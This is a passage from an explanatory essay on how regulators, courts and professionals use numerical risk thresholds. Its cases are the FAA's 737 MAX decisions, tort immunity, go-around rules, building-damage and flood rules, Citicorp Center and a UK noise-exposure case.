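The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the estimate would rise to 150 crashes over the life of the fleet, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to about one in five.

The FAA had some reason to doubt the assumption. By December, Indonesian investigators had reported that the same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before the crash, and that a different crew had landed it safely. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault on a passenger flight, one had lost the aircraft. Two flights are very little evidence, and they were examined only because one of them crashed. But if half of all crews facing the fault would lose the aircraft, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about one.

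In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency about the test.

In its 2025 draft, the FAA tells engineers who are very uncertain to recalculate with high and low inputs, especially for assumptions about human reliability. It also tells them not to use deliberately conservative values, which could overstate a risk and draw resources away from other dangers. This is close to the opposite of a cannot-rule-out rule. The FAA also requires engineers in the draft to check an estimate against past events, and the MAX estimate would have matched them poorly. About 240 of the aircraft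 had entered service in the 17 months before the Lion Air crash and had flown for perhaps 170 aircraft-years in total. The estimated rate implied about 0.02 crashes over that much flying, but there had been one. Bad luck and the benefit the FAA expected from its directive could each account for some of the gap, but a best estimate that far below the record needed an explanation.

It is unclear how the board should have treated these doubts. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an expert panel's review, found that neither the handbook nor the FAA's order on monitoring safety explained how uncertainty in the results should affect a decision.

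### What the FAA said about its decision

Dickson defended the decision before the committee in December 2019. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), a summary from the US aerospace engineers' institute, reports that the FAA had believed its emergency directive was enough. Dickson also testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. In later written answers, however, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down. He also said the agency had already decided to require a design change by the time it issued the directive.

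The two answers are partly compatible, since a full investigation took a year and MCAS was not the only cause under study. But the FAA knew enough to identify the fault it wanted removed. Bahrami made the agency's better argument, that pilots "are part of the system" and aircraft designers routinely rely on them to deal with failures. That holds for many failures, but it was a weak basis for this decision because the pilots had only just learned of MCAS and the directive required no simulator training.

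The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had known about the estimate, because the agency refused to answer that question or hand over its internal messages. The committee's report also deserves some caution. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the figures for crashes and deaths come from the FAA's documents and briefings, and Dickson did not dispute them in the answers the report quotes.

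On 17 December 2018, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed MCAS. Boeing had not used the simulator to test what would happen if one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it judged that combination "extremely improbable", a term that the certification figure helps define. Boeing saw no violation in not running this test, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 found no noncompliance either.

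### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew had followed Boeing's procedures and still could not control the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board later argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly. The directive relied on a procedure that was inadequate if the Ethiopian account is right. If the American account is right, a second crew had failed to carry out the procedure despite the directive. Two of the three crews known to have faced the failure had now crashed. If each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, the chance of at least two crashes among three crews would be about 1 in 3,400.

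China and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify doing so. The foreign regulators had acted because two crashes of a new model were similar, while the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes shared a cause.

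The FAA received that evidence the next morning, when Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft. Boeing also told him that a part found at the crash site indicated that the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami told Elwell that they had to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m. The ban lasted until November 2020.

The FAA could ground the MAX without the risk reaching a particular level. Its legal powers and the guideline were the same in March as in December, but by March there was stronger evidence that a second crew could fail to overcome the fault despite the directive.

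Boeing bore most of the legal consequences. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, and later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia. The charge concerned what two Boeing pilots had told the agency about MCAS before the crashes, not the decision to keep the aircraft flying.

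### Whether the government could be liable

People harmed by careless federal officials can sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the government keeps its immunity for "discretionary functions". Congress made this exception to stop courts from using injury claims to second-guess policy decisions. The Supreme Court set out how to identify discretionary functions in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988).

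Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data its regulations required, and that another had released a batch that did not meet the standards. The Court first asked whether the officials had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes a course of action, an employee "has no rightful option but to adhere to the directive", and immunity does not apply. If the officials did have a choice, a court must ask whether it was the kind of judgment the exception protects, one based on considerations of public policy.

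The Court unanimously let the case proceed. An official who issued a licence without the required data broke a specific instruction and made no policy judgment. The claim about the batch could also succeed if, as the family alleged, the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking those that failed, even though the regulations did not require such testing. An agency's own policy could therefore remove its officials' discretion if it left them no room to depart from it.

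*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step easier for the government. Thomas Gaubert, the largest shareholder in a Texas savings institution, sought $100 million from the United States, claiming that federal regulators had mismanaged the institution by interfering in its daily business. The Court held that immunity covers day-to-day decisions as well as high-level planning. Where a statute, regulation or agency guideline gives an official discretion, courts must presume that the official's choices are grounded in policy. The official's own reasons do not matter, so long as the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis". Immunity does not cover careless driving on official business, because driving decisions have nothing to do with regulatory policy.

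A claim over the December decision would probably fail at both steps. The FAA's guideline values do not prescribe a course of action, and the review board may consider other factors. Deciding whether to ground a fleet means weighing safety against disruption and judging how far to trust an estimate, which a court could easily describe as policy. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court had already protected the FAA's system of spot-checking manufacturers during certification. Under *Gaubert*, the claimants could not overcome the presumption by showing that the board had given the matter little thought.

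A small change of wording could alter the result, even if the number stayed the same. If the FAA had adopted a policy that aircraft "must not" carry passengers above an individual risk of 10^-5 per flight-hour, an official who calculated a higher risk and allowed flights to continue would have been in much the same position as one who licensed a vaccine without the data. The claimants would still have had to prove negligence, but the government could not have ended the case by pointing to its discretion, even if the policy was not a regulation.

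Some of the FAA's duties to study may already be of this kind. Its safety-monitoring order requires engineers to calculate and record certain risk values once an issue reaches the analysis stage. Officials who skipped the calculation would have a weaker claim to immunity than officials who made it and then decided to wait. The law thus gives an agency a reason to keep its guidelines advisory. A binding limit would protect the public better, but it would expose the agency to lawsuits whenever an official failed to apply it.

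### A mandatory rule that few crews follow

Airlines have some thresholds that, on paper, leave pilots almost no choice. An aircraft coming in to land must be "stable" by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Typical company rules require it to be on the correct path, close to its target speed, set up for landing and descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. If it is not, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. This duty to halt applies without the pilots first having to estimate the probability of an accident.

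Crews rarely follow the rules that require them to go around when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in about 3% of those cases. Out of 1,000 approaches, the rules would require 35 to 40 go-arounds, and crews would make about one.

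The foundation considers the failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents. Its study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the end or side of a runway, found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. It also states that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this figure is less reliable. It appears to come from multiplying 83% by the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, many of which are not runway excursions. Neither percentage measures the risk of continuing an unstable approach, and the great majority of unstable approaches that are continued end in a normal landing.

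Those uneventful landings help to explain why pilots ignore the rule. For the foundation's project, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Pilots who had continued to land remembered feeling less at risk than those who had gone around, talking less with their colleague about the instability, and being more confident that they could correct it before touchdown. Many pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and saw little sign that their companies enforced them. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it seemed at the time. But the low rate of go-arounds can be measured without the survey, because aircraft record their speed, height and rate of descent.

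Crews who continue an unstable approach are like Schauer's skilled driver on the empty motorway, except that no officer is likely to stop them. Managers can see unstable landings in the flight data, and if they do nothing, crews learn that the company treats its limit as optional. Going around also has risks. Blajev and Curtis report that about one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as an aircraft exceeding its performance limits. They recommend that airlines revise the criteria and the heights at which they apply, so that pilots see them as relevant, and that managers follow up when crews break the criteria.

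## Damaged buildings: percentage rules that require strengthening

After an earthquake, fire or flood in the United States, two percentage rules can determine whether an owner may simply repair a building or must also make it safer. One is based on how much strength the building has lost, and the other on the cost of repairs relative to the building's value. Both bind owners once a state or town adopts them, unlike the advisory figures that the NRC and the FAA used.

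### Lost strength

The International Existing Building Code is a model code that states and cities adopt, often with changes. Its term for damage serious enough to change the owner's duties is "substantial structural damage". The International Code Council's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2025) reprints the 2024 definition, which a building can meet in any of three ways:

- In any storey and any horizontal direction, the walls or frames have lost "more than 33 percent" of their capacity to resist sideways forces such as wind and earthquakes.
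- Columns or walls that support more than 30% of the total floor and roof area have lost more than 20% of their capacity, and what remains is less than 75% of what the code requires in a new building.
- Parts that hold up snow on more than 30% of the roof have lost more than 20% of their capacity, and the remainder is again below 75% of the requirement for a new building.

Suppose the ground-floor walls of a brick building could resist 900 kilonewtons of north–south force before an earthquake. If an engineer estimates that they can now resist 610, the loss is 32% and the building stays under the limit. If the estimate is 600, the loss is 33.3%, just over the limit. Few engineers could estimate the strength of cracked brickwork to within 10 kilonewtons.

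The second test also depends on how strong the building was before the damage. Columns that exactly met today's standard and lost 22% of their capacity would keep 78% of the requirement and fall outside the definition. Columns in an older building that started at 90% of the standard would keep only 70% after the same loss and fall within the definition.

When the parts of a building that resist sideways forces are damaged, the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Substantial structural damage to vertical elements of the lateral-force-resisting system* requires a registered design professional to evaluate the building and send the findings to the building official. The owner must then strengthen the building if restoring it to its earlier state would leave it too weak for the wind and earthquake forces in the code. For damaged parts that carry weight, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Section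 405, Structural* (2020) doesn't require an evaluation first, and owners must rebuild those parts to carry the loads that apply to new buildings.

Cities set different thresholds. In Portland, Oregon, owners of buildings that have lost up to 50% of their capacity to resist sideways forces generally have to bring only the damaged parts up to current rules, according to a city notice. An archived version of the San Francisco Building Code lets owners restore a building to its earlier condition if the damage is below the "substantial" level. But after relatively mild shaking, the city lowers the threshold for required strengthening to a 10% loss of capacity, presumably because a building damaged in a small earthquake may collapse in a large one.

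Crossing the threshold can greatly increase the cost of a repair. Gwenyth Searer, an engineer who proposed a change to the definition in 2025, cites a study she co-wrote of repairs in Oakland after the 1989 earthquake. Repairing and upgrading a building cost between 53% and 3,370% more than only repairing it. Several projects cost about 400% more, which would turn a $100,000 repair into a $500,000 project. Searer was arguing for a narrower rule, and the range is very wide, but even a 53% increase gives an owner a reason to look for an engineer who will estimate the loss at 32%, just under the threshold.

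Searer proposed that the code not count plasterboard removed during clean-up as damage. After a fire, contractors often strip out wet plasterboard, which in many older buildings helps to resist sideways forces. An engineer who counts the missing boards as lost capacity could find that the clean-up has pushed the building over the 33% threshold.

### Half the market value

The flood rule comes from the National Flood Insurance Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Towns that join must enforce building standards in areas with a high risk of flooding. The Code of Federal Regulations (44 CFR 59.1) defines "substantial damage" as damage of any origin, including fire, for which the cost of restoring a building "would equal or exceed 50 percent of the market value" it had before the damage.

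FEMA's *Substantial Damage Quick Guide* tells local officials to assess damaged buildings before repairs begin. The owner of a substantially damaged house must bring it up to current flood standards, which often means raising it on higher foundations. Owners can also demolish and rebuild, or move the house out of the flood area (FEMA, 2013). They can't avoid these requirements by planning a cheaper, partial repair, because the calculation uses the cost of full restoration whatever work they do.

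Consider a house worth $200,000 without its land, which the rule excludes:

| Repair estimate | Market value | Ratio | Must meet current flood standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98,000 | $200,000 | 49% | No |
| $102,000 | $200,000 | 51% | Yes |
| $102,000 | $210,000 | 48.6% | No |
| $98,000 | $190,000 | 51.6% | Yes |

A $4,000 difference between two builders' estimates changes the result, and so does a 5% difference between two appraisals. If raising the house would cost $120,000, an owner at 51% could avoid that expense by finding a builder whose estimate is $4,000 lower. Honest errors in estimates and appraisals are larger than these differences. If each could be wrong by 10%, a house with a calculated ratio of exactly 50% might have a true ratio anywhere from 41% to 61%.

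Officials can stop owners from exploiting that uncertainty. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Substantial Improvement and Substantial Damage* makes each community responsible for defining how it determines market value and for checking repair estimates. If a town chooses its method before the storm, owners can't collect several appraisals and submit the most favorable one, though the town's appraisals may still be wrong. Towns may also set a threshold below 50 percent, which covers more houses but leaves the same problem for houses near the new threshold.

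FEMA acknowledges in a training course for local officials that the rule is hard to administer. The agency also says that applying the rule is the only time a town's flood regulations can reduce damage to existing buildings. Without it, owners could rebuild the same vulnerable house after every flood.

### Lee County after Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian hit southwest Florida in September 2022. FEMA's fact sheet *Substantial Damage Determinations* (2022), published that October, explains that local building officials or floodplain managers, not FEMA, decide which houses have crossed the 50% threshold. FEMA can penalise a community that fails to enforce the rules. It warned Lee County in a letter that such a failure could lead to a worse insurance rating, probation or suspension from the flood insurance programme.

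FEMA discounts flood insurance in communities that do more than the minimum it requires, and policyholders in unincorporated Lee County received 25% off. According to the county's *Learn more about the post-hurricane Ian Floodplain Management Compliance Response to FEMA*, the agency confirmed that rating in February 2023. E&E News' *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty* reports that FEMA asked the county that December for nearly 600 building permits and threatened enforcement if it did not supply them. In March 2024, FEMA told the county and four of its municipalities that they would lose their discounts. In Lee County, the discount was worth about $370 a year on an average policy.

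FEMA sources told WGCU (2024), a local broadcaster, that the reasons were a large amount of unpermitted work, missing documentation and poor monitoring of flood areas, including substantially damaged buildings. The county complained that it had received no written details, and maintained that it had met the federal minimum and also enforced Florida's higher standards. According to the Cape Coral Breeze (2024), the city of Cape Coral said its staff had done the "often upsetting and challenging work" of enforcing the 50% rule, and the county manager demanded an appeal process. FEMA then agreed to look again. The Miami Herald reported in *Southwest Florida may keep flood insurance discounts after all as FEMA reevaluates* that talks had revealed a series of "miscommunications" and that residents might keep their discounts.

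The public argument was about missing records, not whether a particular house stood at 49% or 51%. Without permits and estimates, FEMA could not tell whether local officials had calculated the percentage correctly, or at all. Its penalty was also poorly targeted. Everyone with a federal flood policy would have lost the discount, including those who had raised their houses. An owner who had rebuilt without a permit would have paid only a few hundred dollars more a year and avoided a much larger bill.

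### Approval by an official and the duty to speak up

Engineers have more influence over how the structural rule applies than over how the flood rule does, because they estimate the lost capacity. They can also propose an alternative design, which officials may generally approve if it performs at least as well as the one the code prescribes. With an official's approval, an owner may also alter a building under the laws in force when it was built. This exception does not cover the code's main structural provisions, or alterations in a flood area that cost enough to count as "substantial improvement".

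An engineer may also believe that a building is dangerous even if it has crossed no percentage threshold or an official has approved it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* covers such cases without a numerical threshold. Engineers whose judgment is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Client confidentiality does not apply where the code requires disclosure. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, engineers must notify the authorities and withdraw from the work.

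How far an engineer must go is less clear. In one of the society's ethics cases, an engineer learned that the new owner of a barn he had designed had removed parts of the columns and footings holding up the roof, with the town's approval. The engineer feared that the barn could collapse under heavy snow. He notified an authority, as the code requires, by telling the town supervisor, who promised to look into it but did nothing.

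### Citicorp Center

William LeMessurier had more power to act because he was the structural engineer of the dangerous building, Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan. It stood on four tall columns, one at the middle of each side, to leave room for a church at one corner. The tower opened in 1977, and the following summer he calculated how diagonal winds, which strike two sides at once, would affect it. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), he had previously checked only winds blowing straight at a side, the one calculation the city's code required.

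The diagonal winds increased the strain in half of the tower's braces by 40%. Welded joints could have withstood this, but the builder had used bolts, which were cheaper, and LeMessurier's New York office had agreed. Wind pulls the joints apart while the building's weight presses them together, so the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, they carry 65, an increase of 160%.

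His staff had also classed the braces as trusses rather than columns, which exempted the joints from a safety factor in the steel industry's specification. The building had passed the code's wind check but lacked a margin that engineers would normally have included. The wind check itself was less strict than some engineers expected. Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, citing a 2002 article by Kremer, notes that the city had required designs to resist wind from any direction until 1968, and that engineers still usually considered diagonal winds for tall buildings in the early 1970s. Meeting the official minimum might not have protected LeMessurier from liability, just as it does not always protect employers sued over noise at work.

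Using wind-tunnel data and weather records, LeMessurier estimated a 1 in 16 chance each year of a storm that would topple the tower. A damper, a 410-ton concrete block that moved to counter the building's sway, reduced this to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. Over ten years, the chance of such a storm was about 48% without the damper and 17% with it. LeMessurier recalled thinking that the problem was "so sharply defined that there's no choice to make", although no rule set a probability at which he had to act.

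Within days LeMessurier told his insurers' lawyers, Citicorp and the city. The tower stayed open during the repairs. Tenants used their offices by day, and welders fixed steel plates over more than 200 joints at night. Leslie Robertson, an engineer the lawyers brought in, refused to count the damper as a safety measure because nobody had proved it would work as one. He pressed for plans to evacuate the tower and the surrounding streets. On 1 September a hurricane headed for New York before turning out to sea. The welders finished in October, and Citicorp accepted $2 million from LeMessurier and his partners.

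LeMessurier was candid with officials but helped mislead the public. Citicorp's press release said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and the city's building commissioner told reporters that the work was a prudent response to new weather data, which LeMessurier had passed on as a possible cover story. The current NSPE code requires engineers to alert the proper authorities, as he did, but also forbids statements containing "a material misrepresentation of fact".

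### Who found the flaw, and how great it was

Morgenstern credited a phone call from a male engineering student in New Jersey, whose name had been lost. Others later identified the student as Diane Hartley, who wrote her Princeton thesis on the tower. In *Citicorp Building*, Lee DeCarolis says he made the call as a first-year architecture student and never told LeMessurier that anything was wrong. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Michael Greenburg's 2025 book *The Great Miscalculation*, suggests a way to reconcile the accounts, in which Hartley never spoke to LeMessurier but raised questions that eventually reached him. In each account, LeMessurier did the calculation himself.

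The size of the danger is more seriously in doubt. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) modelled a similar tower in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base*. In their model, diagonal winds put 20% to 30% less demand on the main columns and braces than winds blowing straight at a side. But the modelled tower stood in open terrain without neighbouring buildings. The researchers also lacked complete blueprints and chose the sizes of the members themselves, so their results can't show whether the real tower's bolts were strong enough.

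In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh later examined the original wind-tunnel results, which included the surrounding buildings. He thinks LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as two full-strength winds on adjacent sides, peaking at the same moment. That would double the stress in some braces, but real gusts do not peak together so exactly. Duthinh notes that the current US standard counts such simultaneous loads at 75% each. Even so, a brace that both winds strain equally would bear one and a half times the stress of a single wind, so the standard is weak evidence that the original joints were safe.

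A 2025 review by ASCE, the US civil engineers' society, still describes the danger as real and puts the annual chance of collapse at 1 in 50. LeMessurier could not have run the modern analysis in 1978, and he had the tower's wind-tunnel experts check his concern before he acted. But his internal report on the mistakes stayed confidential until Morgenstern described it in 1995, and in 2019 Park and colleagues noted that neither the full report nor the original wind-tunnel report was apparently public yet. Other engineers therefore had little chance for decades to check the estimate that justified the repairs.

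## Noise at work: whether meeting the official number ends the employer's duty

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. Until 1989 the noise there stayed below the official limit, but it still slightly damaged her hearing and contributed to her tinnitus (ringing in the ears). In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011), three of the five UK Supreme Court judges decided that her employer had done enough by keeping to the limit. The other two would have held the employer liable from 1978, partly because the document that set the limit included a warning that keeping to it would not protect everyone.

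### Noise below the limit

The limit was 90 dB(A), a decibel measure that gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best. Damage depends on how loud a noise is and how long it lasts, so engineers average it over an eight-hour working day. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, found that Mrs Baker had worked in noise of about 85 dB(A), and never much more than 86.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so the gap between 85 and 90 dB(A) is larger than it looks. An increase of d decibels multiplies the sound energy by 10^(d/10), so 3 dB doubles it and 5 dB more than triples it. Four hours at 93 dB(A) therefore deliver as much energy as eight hours at 90. At 85 dB(A), Mrs Baker received about a third of the daily energy the limit allowed. But exposure builds up over a working life, and 18 years at 85 dB(A) deliver as much energy as nearly six years at 90.

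People's ears vary greatly, and nobody can tell in advance who will suffer. In December 1982 the work studies department at Pretty Polly, another of the employers in the case, produced a memorandum with estimates from an international standard of how many workers would suffer hearing damage:

| Daily noise | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dB(A) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
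| 85 dB(A) | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 90 dB(A) | 10% | 16% | 21% |

The memorandum did not define "damage". An insurer's paper from 1977 predicted that at most 1% of workers would suffer "social handicap" after 30 years at 90 dB(A), while Pretty Polly's figure for the same exposure was 18%. Both figures can be right if they refer to different degrees of deafness. How well the limit protected workers therefore depended on how much hearing loss counted as harm.

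### The code and the later regulations

In 1963 a government committee under Sir Alan Wilson advised against early legislation on noise because it feared that minimum standards "would tend to suggest that compliance with these standards was all that was needed", even where serious hazards remained at lower levels.

The Department of Employment published a voluntary code of practice in 1972. The code described 90 dB(A) as a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one, and warned that keeping to it would not necessarily remove all risk. Apart from rules for woodworking and tractor cabs, Britain had no binding noise limits until regulations made in 1989 took effect on 1 January 1990. Stricter regulations replaced these in 2005.

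| Rules | Daily noise | What the employer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 code | 90 dB(A) | Reduce the noise or, if that was impracticable, provide ear protectors |
| 1989 regulations | 85 dB(A) | Make ear protectors available |
| 1989 regulations | 90 dB(A) | Reduce exposure where reasonably practicable and ensure that workers wore ear protectors |
| 2005 regulations | 80 dB(A) | Make ear protectors available on request |
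| 2005 regulations | 85 dB(A) | Provide ear protectors and ensure that workers wear them |
| 2005 regulations | 87 dB(A) | Keep exposure below this limit, counting the effect of ear protectors |

The 1989 regulations set action levels at 85 and 90 dB(A). Both created a duty to mitigate, but at 85 dB(A) workers could choose whether to wear ear protectors. Under the 2005 regulations, Mrs Baker's employer would have had to make sure she wore them.

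### Why the majority accepted 90

British courts usually judge negligence claims against employers by what a reasonable and prudent employer would have done, a test Mr Justice Swanwick set out in 1968. An employer may follow a recognised general practice unless the practice is clearly bad in the light of common sense or newer knowledge. The employer must also keep up with developing knowledge, and may have to take extra precautions if it knows more than the average employer. The Supreme Court's judges all accepted this test but agreed on little else, according to *Factory fit* in Solicitors Journal.

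Lord Mance and Lord Dyson, with whom Lord Saville agreed, held that the code set an acceptable standard for ordinary employers. An expert committee had prepared it using the latest research. Lord Dyson took the code's warning to mean that the risk below 90 dB(A) was small enough to accept, and people in the industry had understood it the same way. Engineers advised their clients to meet the 90 dB(A) limit, and a factory inspector who measured 89 dB(A) at Pretty Polly in 1975 recommended no action.

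A British Standard published in 1976 gave employers a way to estimate how many workers a given level of noise would harm. Lord Mance thought this made no difference, because the standard left the choice of a limit to the code and the figures had no natural cut-off. Among 60-year-olds with 40 years of exposure, noise of 86 dB(A) added about 6 percentage points to the share with a certain degree of hearing loss, while 85 dB(A) added 5 points and 84 dB(A) added 4. Somebody had to decide which increase was acceptable, and the government had done so. If employers could not rely on that decision, Lord Mance argued, they would have to act on every risk that was more than trivial unless the cost was prohibitive.

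The majority agreed with Judge Inglis that employers could rely on the code until they generally knew of a 1986 European directive requiring some protection at 85 dB(A) and above. The government consulted on the directive in 1987 and 1988. Judge Inglis allowed employers two more years to introduce ear protection, so ordinary employers were not negligent before 1 January 1990.

Lord Dyson did not think following an official code was always a defence. The defence might fail if lobbying had weakened the code, if workers, employers and legislators had all become apathetic about the danger, or if the code had fallen behind the science. He found that none of these applied to the noise limit.

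### The case against relying on the code

Lord Kerr, who dissented, drew the opposite conclusion from the code's warning. The code did not estimate how many people would lose hearing below 90 dB(A), or how much they would lose, so employers had no basis for assuming that the harm was small. They knew only that an unknown minority of their workers was at risk, and they owed that minority the same duty of care as their other workers.

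From 1976 employers could use the British Standard to estimate how large the minority was. Judge Inglis had also found that cost was never a good reason to refuse voluntary ear protection below 90 dB(A). Lord Kerr concluded that employers should have offered it from 1977. He criticised an engineer who testified to advising companies on how to comply with the code rather than on how to avoid foreseeable harm. He thought that asking an adviser the wrong question should not relieve an employer of liability.

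The two sides disagreed less about the science than about who could decide what risk was acceptable. Lord Clarke, the other dissenter, observed that the science had hardly changed since 1970, while the level of risk that industry and regulators were prepared to disregard had changed. Lord Saville thought the dissenters relied too much on hindsight and placed an undue burden on employers.

The hindsight objection is weak, because employers could read the warning in the code itself. In 1975 the government's noise sub-committee defended the limit partly because it concentrated "limited resources" on the workers at greatest risk. It also believed that the share of workers with unacceptable hearing loss fell rapidly below 90 dB(A). Inspectors with too little time had good reason to start with the noisiest factories, but a company that could hand out ear protectors cheaply had much less reason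 to wait.

Judge Inglis accepted that none of the employers had asked which of their workers were at risk below 90 dB(A), or how great the risk was, but he held that the code excused them from asking. The Wilson committee had feared this effect. Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, where leakage drew little attention because it was well below the licence limit.

### Employers who knew more

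Mrs Baker brought one of seven test claims against four employers. She was the only claimant who proved that noise at work had damaged her hearing, but the judges still had to decide when each employer's duty began, because their answer would affect other claims.

In 1982 Courtaulds, the parent company of one employer, opposed a European proposal to require protection from 85 dB(A). It objected to the cost and did not claim that such noise was harmless. In 1983 its legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone working between 85 and 90 dB(A). Pretty Polly's staff had drawn up their table of risks in December 1982. Judge Inglis held that both companies understood the danger by the beginning of 1983. He allowed them two years to act, so they were negligent if they had not protected their workers by 1985.

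Lord Mance thought this was unfair. He argued that neither company had discovered any fact unknown to the rest of the industry, and that the judge had penalised them for taking the risk more seriously but not acting quickly enough. Lord Dyson replied that an employer that has concluded a limit is no longer acceptable cannot use it as a defence. Lord Mance did not win a majority for treating all the employers alike, and the 1985 date stood.

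| Court or judges | Ordinary employers negligent from | Better-informed employers negligent from | Breach of the Factories Act from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Inglis (2007) | January 1990 | January 1985 | Same dates as negligence |
| Court of Appeal (2009) | January 1988 | Late 1983 | January 1978 |
| Supreme Court majority (2011) | January 1990 | January 1985 | Same dates as negligence |
| Supreme Court dissenters (2011) | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | 1978 |

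Under Lord Dyson's approach, an employer can benefit from knowing less. Guy Warwick, a clothing company with fewer than 400 employees, had apparently never heard of the 1972 code, yet it could rely on the code's limit until 1990. Courtaulds, which had studied the problem, lost that protection five years earlier. Judge Inglis admitted this was unattractive but thought it inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood.

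Employers have only a limited incentive to stay ignorant, because courts also consider what they ought to have known. But a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to write down that it considers an official limit too weak, because that record, like a breach of the company's own policy, may become evidence against it. Lord Mance's approach would have reduced that problem, but it would also have allowed a company to keep exposing workers to a danger that its own staff had told it to address.

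### What is "reasonably practicable"

Mrs Baker's second claim was under the Factories Act 1961, which required that a workplace "shall, so far as is reasonably practicable, be made and kept safe". The worker had to prove that the workplace was unsafe. The employer then had to prove that making it safe had not been reasonably practicable.

The Court of Appeal had decided this claim in her favour. It held that what is safe does not change with time, and that an official view of acceptable risk was irrelevant under the Act. Judge Inglis had valued her injury at £5,000, and the Court of Appeal awarded her two-thirds of that because 12 of her 18 years of exposure came after January 1978.

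The Supreme Court's majority held instead that safety must be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time. Mrs Baker's workplace was safe by the standards of the 1972 code, so her employer did not need to show what was reasonably practicable. The dissenters thought this confused whether a workplace was safe with whether a precaution was reasonably practicable. Lord Kerr wrote that an unsafe place does not become safe because people believe it is, however good their reasons. In their view, what an employer could have foreseen mattered only to the second question, and ear protectors were cheap. Lord Clarke added that employers are better able than workers to investigate risks and insure against them.

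The best-known explanation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith compared the decision to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it on the other. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must make this comparison before an accident happens. In court, it must prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board lost because it failed to do so.

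In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), by contrast, a mine owner won after a hidden geological fault brought down a roof. The danger was very rare, and propping every roof would have been expensive, would not have fully protected the miners, and might have made them overconfident.

It is not entirely clear how far the cost of a precaution must exceed its benefit before an employer may refuse it. In *Baker*, Lord Mance called the requirement of a "substantial disproportion" an unjustified addition to the words of the Act, while Lord Kerr insisted on gross disproportion. The majority did not need to settle the point, since it had already found the workplace safe. If Lord Mance is right, an employer could refuse a precaution that costs only a little more than it is worth, whereas the test in *Edwards* would require the employer to pay for it.

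### Three zones of risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses numbers to decide when this weighing should take place. In its guidance on major industrial hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the regulator uses the same three zones as in British nuclear regulation. In the middle or "tolerable" zone, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, often shortened to ALARP. The guideline boundaries, from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, are annual probabilities of death for one person:

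| Zone | Worker | Member of the public | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
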